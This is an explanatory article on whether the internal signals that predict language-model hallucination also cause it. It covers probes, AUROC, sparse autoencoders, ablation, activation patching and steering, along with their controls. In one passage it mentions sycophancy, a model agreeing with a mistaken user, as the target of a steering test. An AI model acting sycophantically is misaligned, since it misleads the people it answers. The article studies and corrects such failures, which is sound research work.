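# Whether the internal features that detect hallucination also cause it

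## Hallucination, detectors and the parts of a model they read

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output is sometimes fluent and confident but false, or conflicts with a document in its input. Researchers call both failures hallucination. Many of them have built detectors, which predict whether an answer is wrong from the model's output or from the numbers inside the network, and the better detectors are far more accurate than chance. It is less clear whether the internal numbers used for these predictions help produce the error, work against it or merely accompany it. Anyone who hopes to reduce hallucination by changing those numbers needs to know which.

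### Two kinds of hallucination, and abstention

A factual hallucination is a fluent but false answer about the world that a model gives without a source text to rely on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

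A contextual hallucination is an answer that contradicts the text in the model's input or has no support there. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document according to which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is a contextual hallucination, even though it is true. An answer can also be faithful to the input but false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If a model is asked who holds the office today and copies that name, its answer is faithful to the passage but wrong.

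The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Bang and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" and "intrinsic", and define an extrinsic hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data, regardless of the facts. By their definition, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. They argue that judging truth requires a source outside the model, sometimes a controversial one, and that hallucination and lack of knowledge need different remedies, since abstaining prevents invention without adding knowledge. They concede that their definition is hard to apply, because support for a claim could be anywhere in the training data. Studies that grade answers against a reference answer mark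 "Tokyo" as wrong, so a detector trained on those grades detects errors, including those caused by outdated knowledge.

"I don't know" is an abstention, which may be unhelpful but asserts nothing false, so it belongs to neither kind. A factual question therefore has three possible outcomes (right, wrong, abstained), and a model's error count depends heavily on how often it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made many fewer errors. Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining rewards guesses, which they think is one reason hallucination persists. Another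 is that some facts in the pretraining text, such as a birthday that appears only once, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out.

Abstaining for lack of information also differs from refusing a harmful request. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, and only the first is relevant here.

### From a question to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to a running vector. The birthday question can illustrate this process.

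The model splits the question into tokens and looks up a vector for each, a list of about 4,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then adds two updates to it, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward (MLP) block. In a simplified form of the notation that Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, use, with h(ℓ) for the stream after layer ℓ:

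h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

An attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At the last token of the question, a head computes a positive weight for every position up to and including that one, and the weights sum to 1. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at the last token. A head that puts most of its weight on the tokens of "Kalai" therefore moves information that earlier layers wrote at the name to the end of the question.

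The MLP block processes each position separately. Each of its neurons has an input vector and an output vector. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input vector and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. One can think of the input vector as a pattern to match and the output vector as what the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern is present.

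After the last layer comes a final normalisation, usually LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scaling constants; models such as Llama 2 use a variant that skips the subtraction. The unembedding matrix, W, then turns the normalised vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities:

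P(next token) = softmax(W · LayerNorm(h(L))), where L is the last layer

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens: "03" with a logit of 5, "15" with 4, and "I", the beginning of "I don't know", with 3. Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If all three logits double, the order stays the same but the first probability rises to 0.87. Confidence can therefore change without changing the preferred answer, and LayerNorm is one place where this can happen. A component that writes a large vector in a direction with almost no effect on the logits still increases the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides, so everything else in the residual stream shrinks and the probabilities flatten.

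Because the stream is a sum, researchers can also split each logit into contributions from single heads and neurons, if they hold the normalisation factor fixed. Nguyen and colleagues do this for the choice between answering and abstaining, which they measure by subtracting the highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention from the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer. In the example, this margin is 5 − 3 = 2, which favours answering. Across ten models and three benchmarks, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases on average. The margin was generally lower on unanswerable questions, but it still favoured an answer on 27% of them.

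### Sparse autoencoders

Single entries of the residual stream seldom have a clear meaning, since a network can store many features in overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that researchers train to pull them apart while the language model's own weights stay frozen. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, here with simpler letters:

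z = f(E·h + b), ĥ = g(D·z + c)

The encoder matrix E turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z, and the decoder matrix D turns z into ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the gap between h and ĥ while keeping most entries of z at or near zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction.

Latents come without names, so researchers name them by looking for what the inputs that activate a latent most have in common, or by changing the latent and watching the output. These names are hypotheses, and the obvious kind of name doesn't fit some latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined latents that are active on much of the text and found that some track a token's position or part of speech. The reconstruction is also inexact, so the latents may leave out some of the information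 in the stream entirely.

### How researchers build a detector

Some detectors don't need access to the network's internals. They measure uncertainty in the output probabilities, compare repeated answers to the same question, or check the answer against retrieved evidence. A detector that uses internal signals needs a set of answers, a label for each, a record of the activations, and a classifier.

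Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector for contextual hallucination. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the stretches of text that the source did not support, and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. For every generated token and each of the model's 1,024 heads, the researchers computed the head's average attention weight per source token and per newly generated token. The lookback ratio is the first average divided by the sum of both. A head with averages of 0.004 on the source and 0.001 on the new text has a ratio of 0.8. They averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 1,024 numbers. The regression converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability between 0 and 1.

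A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations is called a probe. Its input is more often the residual stream itself. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) recorded the stream at the last token of right and wrong texts in three models and three datasets, and fitted a logistic regression to it. More elaborate probes add little. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a small neural network's AUROC differed from a linear probe's by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

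AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer higher than a random right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose that three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine what threshold to use for flagging answers. In this example, a threshold of 0.5 would catch two of the three wrong answers and flag one right answer by mistake.

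Researchers compute AUROC on questions kept out of the training set, because a probe with thousands of inputs can fit its training examples almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues trained their probes on four fifths of the data, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth. The average AUROC was 0.952. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a lower AUROC of 0.693 for a projection onto a single direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.578 for the probability that the model assigned to the answer.

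The figure also depends on the test setup. When Chuang and colleagues gave their detector the exact boundaries of supported and unsupported passages, it scored 0.912 on held-out question answering and 0.853 on summaries, which it was not trained on. With fixed chunks of eight tokens, which is closer to real use, the scores were 0.871 and 0.661. On the same chunks, a probe on the residual stream after layer 28 scored higher on question answering, at 0.973, but lower on summaries, at 0.577. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise found near-random performance outside the training data.

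Who wrote the answers matters even more for questions about causes. Lee and colleagues ran right and wrong texts from existing datasets through the models. In a small trial, they applied the direction that separated the average right text from the average wrong one to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated itself. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. A model's activations while it processes a text it didn't write cannot have caused the mistakes in that text. A high score on existing texts is evidence that the network registers a difference between true and false statements, but it doesn't show what happens when the network itself makes a mistake.

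### Where the labels come from

A detector can only be as good as its labels. For a short answer with one accepted form, a program can assign the label by checking for an exact match with the reference. Longer answers need a looser test, such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text, or the judgement of a person or another language model. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors using ROUGE labels and a language model's labels, and their AUROC differed between the two.

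In small checks, language models used as judges have mostly agreed with humans. Chuang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgement on 97% of 70 summaries. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, GPT-4 matched the consensus of three annotators on 97% of 200 examples. The remaining errors are harmless if they are random, but if a judge tends to mark long answers as wrong, a probe that tracks only length will have a good AUROC. Lee and colleagues tested for this. On their data, answer length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.610, and probes they trained on randomly shuffled labels fell to 0.500.

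Answers correctly labelled "wrong" can be wrong for different reasons. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. A model that works on tokens rather than letters has difficulty counting letters, even though it isn't missing a fact. The miscount and the invented birthday are both labelled "wrong", but there is little reason to expect the same part of the network to cause both.

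### The signals in question

Researchers have proposed internal signals of error in most of the parts described above. Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy material from earlier in the input into the answer. Truthfulness heads are attention heads whose outputs allow a probe to tell true statements from false ones. Probe directions are directions in the residual stream along which right and wrong answers separate. Entity-recognition latents are SAE latents that respond to whether the model has information about a named entity. Confidence neurons sharpen or flatten the next-token probabilities but do little to favour any particular token. Hallucination-associated neurons are small sets of MLP neurons chosen because their activity predicts wrong answers.

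The studies agree that internal features can predict hallucination, but this is weaker evidence of a cause than it may look. Huang points out that a successful probe shows only that a signal can be read from some part of the model, which makes that part only a candidate for intervention. To test whether the signal contributes to hallucination, researchers have to remove it (ablation) or add to it (steering) and see whether the answers change.

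## Predicting an error, causing it and being able to correct it

A feature here is any internal quantity that a detector can read. It has a high AUROC if it tends to be more active when the answer is wrong. At least four causal arrangements produce this pattern, and they differ in how removing the feature affects the answers.

### Four relations between a feature and an error

| Relation | Causal diagram | Errors after removal of the feature |
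|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | obscure subject → feature; obscure subject → wrong answer | unchanged |
| Consequence | obscure subject → model settles on a wrong answer → feature | unchanged |
| Mediator | obscure subject → feature → wrong answer | fewer |
| Protective feature | obscure subject → wrong answer; obscure subject → feature → lower chance of a wrong answer | more |

The shared cause is often the subject matter. Models make more mistakes about subjects that seldom appear in their training text, and questions about such subjects contain rarer names. A feature that responds to rare names will predict errors even if no later computation depends on it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a detector can predict errors from the question alone. They used a sentence encoder, a separate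 network with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on the vectors to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. Nothing inside the encoder can have caused Llama's mistakes, because the two networks never interacted.

On ParaRel, where the encoder did best, a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.888, only 0.06 more than the encoder. When Seo and colleagues separated the training and test questions by domain, the encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703. Much of both scores had therefore come from the topic of the question. Llama's representation of the topic could still influence its answers, but a detector can reach a respectable AUROC without detecting any part of the mechanism that produces the error.

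A feature can also result from the model having settled on an answer, or from an error already in the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, researchers inserted errors into the context five models were reasoning from. A linear probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but it did not predict whether they would reach the final answer. Since the researchers had inserted the errors, the errors caused the signal.

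A mediator is a feature on the causal path to the error. For example, a feature might respond to a half-familiar name by raising the logits of answers relative to abstentions, so that the model invents a date when it would otherwise have written "I don't know".

A protective feature responds to the same unfamiliar name but lowers those logits. Because it is active when errors are likely, it correlates with them even though it makes them less likely. SAE latents that respond to unknown entities may be protective in this way. A single feature can also relate to error in several of these ways, for instance by detecting an early leaning towards an answer and then strengthening it.

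### One AUROC, three effects of removal

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 500 about obscure subjects and 500 about famous ones. It gets 300 of the obscure questions and 50 of the famous ones wrong, an overall error rate of 35%. A feature has the value 1 on every obscure question and 0 on every famous one.

The 350 wrong answers and 650 right ones form 227,500 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher value in 300 × 450 = 135,000 pairs. The values are equal in 300 × 200 + 50 × 450 = 82,500 pairs, which count as half:

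AUROC = (135,000 + 41,250) / 227,500 = 0.775

The calculation does not show what role the feature plays. If the feature only shares a cause with the errors, or results from them, removing it leaves the error rate at 35%. If it mediates 100 of the errors, removing it lowers the rate to 25%. If it prevents 100 further errors, removing it raises the rate to 45%.

More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.775 more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing only questions about obscure subjects wouldn't help either. The feature has the same value on all of them, so its AUROC there is 0.5 whether it causes every mistake or none of them.

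### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is necessary for an error if the error would not have happened without it, given the same input and an otherwise unchanged model. It is sufficient if adding it during processing causes the error on a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly. In practice, both are matters of degree. The mediator in the example is necessary for 100 of the 300 errors on obscure subjects. To test its sufficiency, researchers would switch it on for the 450 famous questions that the model answers correctly and count how many answers become wrong. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two features can produce the same error alone.

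An intervention is specific to the extent that its effect comes from the intended feature and leaves unrelated abilities intact. Deleting half of a network, for example, would stop it from giving true dates as well as confident false ones.

Correlated features make it hard to remove the information that predicts an error without removing other information too. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) gives a toy example in which a verb's dictionary form largely reveals whether the verb is singular or plural. Deleting everything that predicts number would then require deleting the dictionary form as well, which in the example erases the whole representation. A similar problem arises with hallucination detectors. If obscure subjects predict errors, removing everything that predicts errors also removes information about the subject, which the model needs to answer at all.

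### Inducing, preventing and correcting errors

Intervention studies often report that "hallucination" rose or fell, which can refer to three different outcomes: a right answer became wrong (an induced error), a wrong answer became an abstention (an error prevented by refusal), or a wrong answer became right (a corrected error).

Causing errors is the easiest of the three, since almost any strong disturbance will make a model less accurate. Even if changing a feature causes more errors than a random change of the same size, that feature may not cause the mistakes the model makes on its own.

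Prevention can look like correction if a study reports only an error rate. Huang separates coverage C (the share of questions the model answers) from two error rates, R_sel (the share of its answers that are wrong) and R_joint (the share of all questions it answers wrongly).

R_joint = C × R_sel

Suppose that an intervention makes the model in the example abstain on every obscure question. Coverage falls from 1 to 0.5, R_sel from 0.35 to 0.10, and R_joint from 0.35 to 0.05. Both error rates improve, but no wrong answer becomes right. The number of right answers falls from 650 to 450, because the model also abstains on the 200 obscure questions it used to answer correctly. This may be a good trade for medical questions, but it does not show that the intervention can recover a fact.

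An error can be corrected only if the right answer is available somewhere. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates errors in which the model's parameters do not hold the answer (HK−) from errors in which the model has the knowledge but still answers incorrectly (HK+). If DeepSeek-V3's weights do not contain Adam Kalai's birthday, some feature may still be the full cause of the model offering a date instead of abstaining. Removing that feature could lead to "I don't know" or a different false date, but would produce the true date only by luck. If the model in the example lacks the relevant fact for 240 of its 300 errors on obscure subjects, no internal change can reliably correct more than the other 60. So when an intervention on a feature corrects nothing, the feature could still have any of the four relations to the error,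 including that of a mediator.

Simhi and colleagues found HK+ errors across models and datasets, so a model that errs often has the knowledge needed for a correction. Telling the two kinds of error apart requires another test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer under some equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting, without added hints. A model that gets enough attempts may pass by guessing, however, and a fact that no tested phrasing brings out may still be in the weights. Even so, a failure to correct errors is much more informative on questions that pass such a test than on an unsorted set of mistakes.

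### From a readable signal to a corrected answer

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, describe an assumption behind much of the research on probes, namely that the directions which predict hallucination also control it. The reasoning is roughly "the probe reads it, so the model uses it, so changing it will fix the answer". Written out in full, it has five claims:

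1. A probe predicts errors from the model's activations.
2. The activations contain information about the error, beyond what the probe could learn from shortcuts in the data.
3. Later parts of the model use this information when they produce the answer.
4. This use makes the wrong answer more likely.
5. Changing the information makes the model give the right answer.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. Researchers had argued over the earlier steps for years, mostly with probes for grammar.

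**A probe's accuracy can partly reflect what the probe itself learns.** In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They compared this with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at the control task only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference (called "selectivity") of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn random tags nearly as well.

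*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word only one tag and so rewards pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the debate, adds that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences.

This matters for hallucination, where each label applies to a whole answer. Words recur between training and test data, but questions seldom do, so memorising random labels does not help a probe on the test data. The shuffled-label test used by Lee and colleagues could therefore rule out some faults in the test procedure, but it could not rule out that the probe relies on the topic. The question-only encoder used by Seo and colleagues is a better control for that.

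**Whether the model uses the information.** Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but probes could still read it from the models with up to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes were about as accurate on models trained on the same amount of unrestricted data. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the models started with. A large language model also learns from a vast range of text, so its activations probably contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to its next answer.

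In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses information by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property in BERT, another early language model, deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still identify the words in a text. Deleting broad parts of speech lowered its accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but BERT's accuracy rose slightly without this information, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, although six is a small number for such a comparison.

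The removal method was a weak point because it often had to delete hundreds of directions from vectors with 768 entries. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests, and in two of them random deletions did more damage than targeted ones. For grammatical relations between words, accuracy was 8.7% after targeted removal and 4.7% after random removal, which is no evidence that BERT used the property. A more precise method needed to delete only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for the random control, which restored the evidence that BERT used the property.

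The layer where a property is easiest to read may also differ from the layer where changing it has the most effect. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another precise removal method, found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had its main effect in layer 11, although linear probes read that information best in earlier layers.

Other results show that probes can sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov's survey describes a study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

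Showing that a model uses a feature doesn't establish whether the feature makes errors more or less likely. Part-of-speech information mattered in BERT because it helped the model, and a feature that protects against errors would also pass a test of whether removing it changes the answers. To support the claim that a feature contributes to hallucination, an experiment must show that removing the feature reduces errors, or that amplifying it increases them, by more than a random control does.

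Roy and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was right, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The best AUROC for each model ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. They also added and subtracted the direction that separated right from wrong answers in the residual stream, at three strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, sign and strength. They give two possible explanations. The direction may only correlate with error, or changing one layer at one position may be the wrong intervention. A third is that the models lacked the knowledge, particularly the smallest ones, which answered only 10 to 13% of the questions correctly. The experiment counted only corrections, so it cannot show whether steering led to abstentions or new errors.

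Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used a task in which missing facts are a less likely explanation for the model's errors. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for urgent action. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. The researchers then steered the model along the direction from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. At low strength, this corrected 5 of the 79 misses and caused 5 new misses among the 65 detected hazards, while a random direction corrected 7 and caused 7. At the highest strength, the missed-to-detected direction corrected 19 misses and caused 4. The researchers did not test a random direction at that strength, but at half of it the random direction caused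 more misses than it corrected, while the missed-to-detected direction still corrected more than it caused.

The steering direction thus seems to influence the replies, although it left 76% of the misses uncorrected. It also differed from the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases, with a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction. Whether a case is hazardous is separate information from whether the model will flag it, so a probe that detects hazardous cases almost perfectly does not necessarily identify what controls the flagging.

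The failure rate is uncertain because a program judged the replies by looking for keywords. With a more lenient program, the share of hazards that the unsteered model flagged rose from 45% to 73%, which suggests that the model had flagged about half of the hazards it seemed to miss, but in words the first program didn't recognize. Some of the 19 corrections may therefore also be only changes in wording.

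## How ablation, patching and steering test a feature

Roy, Basu and their colleagues tested features by adding a vector to the residual stream. Researchers also remove features, copy them from one input to another, scale them, and delete them from the weights. In the table, a(x) is a component's output on input x, h is the residual stream, d is a direction of length 1, and W is a matrix whose output is added to the stream.

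| Intervention | Formula | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | a(x) → 0 | necessity |
| Mean ablation | a(x) → average of a over a set of inputs | necessity |
| Resample ablation | a(x) → a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | necessity |
| Activation patching | a(x) → a(x′), with x′ chosen to differ from x in one respect | necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction of copying |
| Adding a vector | h → h + αd | sufficiency; dose-response if α varies |
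| Scaling a neuron | a(x) → λ·a(x) | dose-response; necessity at λ = 0 |
| Projecting out a direction | W → W − d·dᵀ·W | necessity |

### Ablation

A component may matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because later parts of the model can make up for its loss (self-repair).

The replacement value can determine the result of an ablation. Zero is arbitrary. For a neuron whose activation normally lies between 2 and 4, it is as abnormal as 6. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors mean and resample ablation, which keep activations closer to their usual range. Both remove only the information that varies across the inputs that supply the replacement value. In the earlier example, a feature is 1 on 500 obscure questions and 0 on 500 famous ones. On an obscure question, zero ablation sets the feature to 0, and mean ablation over all 1,000 questions sets it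 to 0.5. The mean over the obscure questions alone is 1, so ablating with that mean changes nothing, even if the feature causes every error.

Ablating a component can also disrupt a model because of the value that replaces the component's output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the input, from "spoofing", in which the replacement value misleads later layers about the input or conflicts with other information they receive. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that least disturbs the model's predictions. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, the constant disturbed predictions 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation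 and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Since a constant carries no information about the input, spoofing must account for the rest of the effect of the other three methods, which is at least two thirds for the median component.

### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching uses a second prompt to control what changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The model first processes a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the researchers store its activations. It then processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". In the last run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the share of the difference that the patch recovers is

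(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 0 after the patch, the share is 4/8, or 0.5.

Copying an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying from corrupted to clean ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model invents a birthday only if two features are both active, one for a familiar-looking name and one for a request to give a date. Copying the name feature alone into a run where both are off has no effect, so it is not sufficient. Switching it off in a run where both are on stops the invention, so it is necessary. If either feature were enough, copying in the name feature would make the model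 invent a birthday, but switching it off would not stop the invention while the other feature was on.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, copied activations from questions about entities the model knew into questions about entities it did not. The two questions differ both in whether the name is familiar and in which entity they are about, so a successful patch may carry either piece of information.

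### Steering, scaling and projection

Adding αd to the residual stream tests whether more of a feature produces more of a behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 with the directions of SAE latents that respond to known or unknown entities. They added these directions at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Researchers can also subtract a direction, but this differs from removing it. If the stream's component along d is 1, subtracting 3d leaves −2, a value that may never occur naturally.

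Scaling multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor λ. A neuron with activation 2 and output vector w adds 2w to the residual stream; with λ = 3, it adds 6w. Scaling has no effect when the activation is zero, so it cannot show whether activating an inactive neuron would cause an error.

Projection removes the part of each matrix's output that lies along d. Ferrando and colleagues applied it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so no component could write along the direction of the unknown-entity latent. Because the edit applies at every layer and token, it tests whether the model depends on the direction at all, but not at which layers or tokens.

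### Choices that change the result

Researchers can use one estimated direction in several interventions, so Huang asks them to specify the transformation, the layers and the token positions. Zhang and Nanda showed how much such choices matter when they patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. Patching several neighbouring layers together gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. The importance of a position also depended on the measure, as the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

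The size of a change is hard to interpret without knowing the norm (length) of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues used values of α between 400 and 550, about twice that norm. Adding a vector twice as long as the stream and at right angles to it makes the stream √5, or about 2.24, times as long. The next LayerNorm then shrinks the stream's original contents to about 45% of their usual size. Some of the effect of steering may come from this shrinkage.

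Counts of right answers or refusals are easy to interpret but can miss a feature's contribution. If the margin in favour of answering is 2 and each of three features contributes 1, removing any one of them leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers and the count doesn't change.

The same contribution from a feature can change an answer's probability a lot or very little, depending on the starting point. With two options, adding 2 to one option's logit margin over the other raises its probability by 46 percentage points if the margin was −1, but by less than 2 points if it was −6. Probabilities also tend to hide features that suppress an answer. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with names, the probability of the right name after corruption averaged 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average, and the measure failed to reveal a head known to work against the right answer.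 A protective feature could escape notice in the same way. Log-probabilities avoid this floor, although they level off once an answer is nearly certain.

**Logit differences.** Both pairs of authors prefer the logit difference, but if the model strongly favours a wrong answer, almost any damage that makes it less certain will look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

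In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four models classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected by choosing A, B or C. They computed steering vectors under one assignment of letters, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. Under the original assignment, steering shifted the log-likelihood margin by 4.63 in the intended direction. When "expected" moved to A, "taboo" to B and "normal" to C, steering still shifted the margin by 3.00 towards the old letters, but by −0.33 towards the intended meanings. The vectors had mostly changed the models' preference for a letter, and this effect emerged mainly in later layers. On another dataset, of moral judgements about actions, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. A higher multiple-choice score for truthfulness could therefore reflect a change in preference for either a letter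 or a meaning. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and freely written answers can lead to different conclusions.

### Controls

The usual control is an intervention of the same size on random units or directions in the same layer. One random direction is not enough, because it can have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered generated stories towards or away from social events, and a single random direction lowered the measured rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of six strengths. Compared with this control, the intended direction still had effects of the expected sign.

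Random directions can also be too easy to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction, including those the model uses. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared three kinds of control for a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a mistaken user. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they scaled each one until it changed the predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector raised the logit margin by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions matched this, although one in twenty exceeded 2.35. Another control used 320 random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations varied most. None of these matched the real vector either, but one in twenty exceeded 3.84.

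For the strictest control, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of examples after swapping the members of randomly chosen pairs. Four of 320 such vectors beat the original, too many to meet the significance threshold set in advance. But all four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the original, so they were largely copies of it. The original vector's failure on this control and its success against fully random directions are both weak evidence.

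*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a clearer result for the same kind of steering vector. The steering vector's mean effect was 0.124, compared with nearly zero for random vectors of equal length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed unrelated prompts just as much. Random vectors with opposite effects cancel out in these averages, so an individual random vector may still have had a large effect.

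It is also useful to compare a steering vector with vectors built for other purposes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector for a particular task had a normalised effect of 0.824 in a Llama model, against at most 0.085 for four comparison directions. In a Qwen model, the task's vector scored 0.544, lower than three non-random comparison vectors, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. Comparing it only with a random direction, which scored 0.175, would have made its effect look specific to the task.

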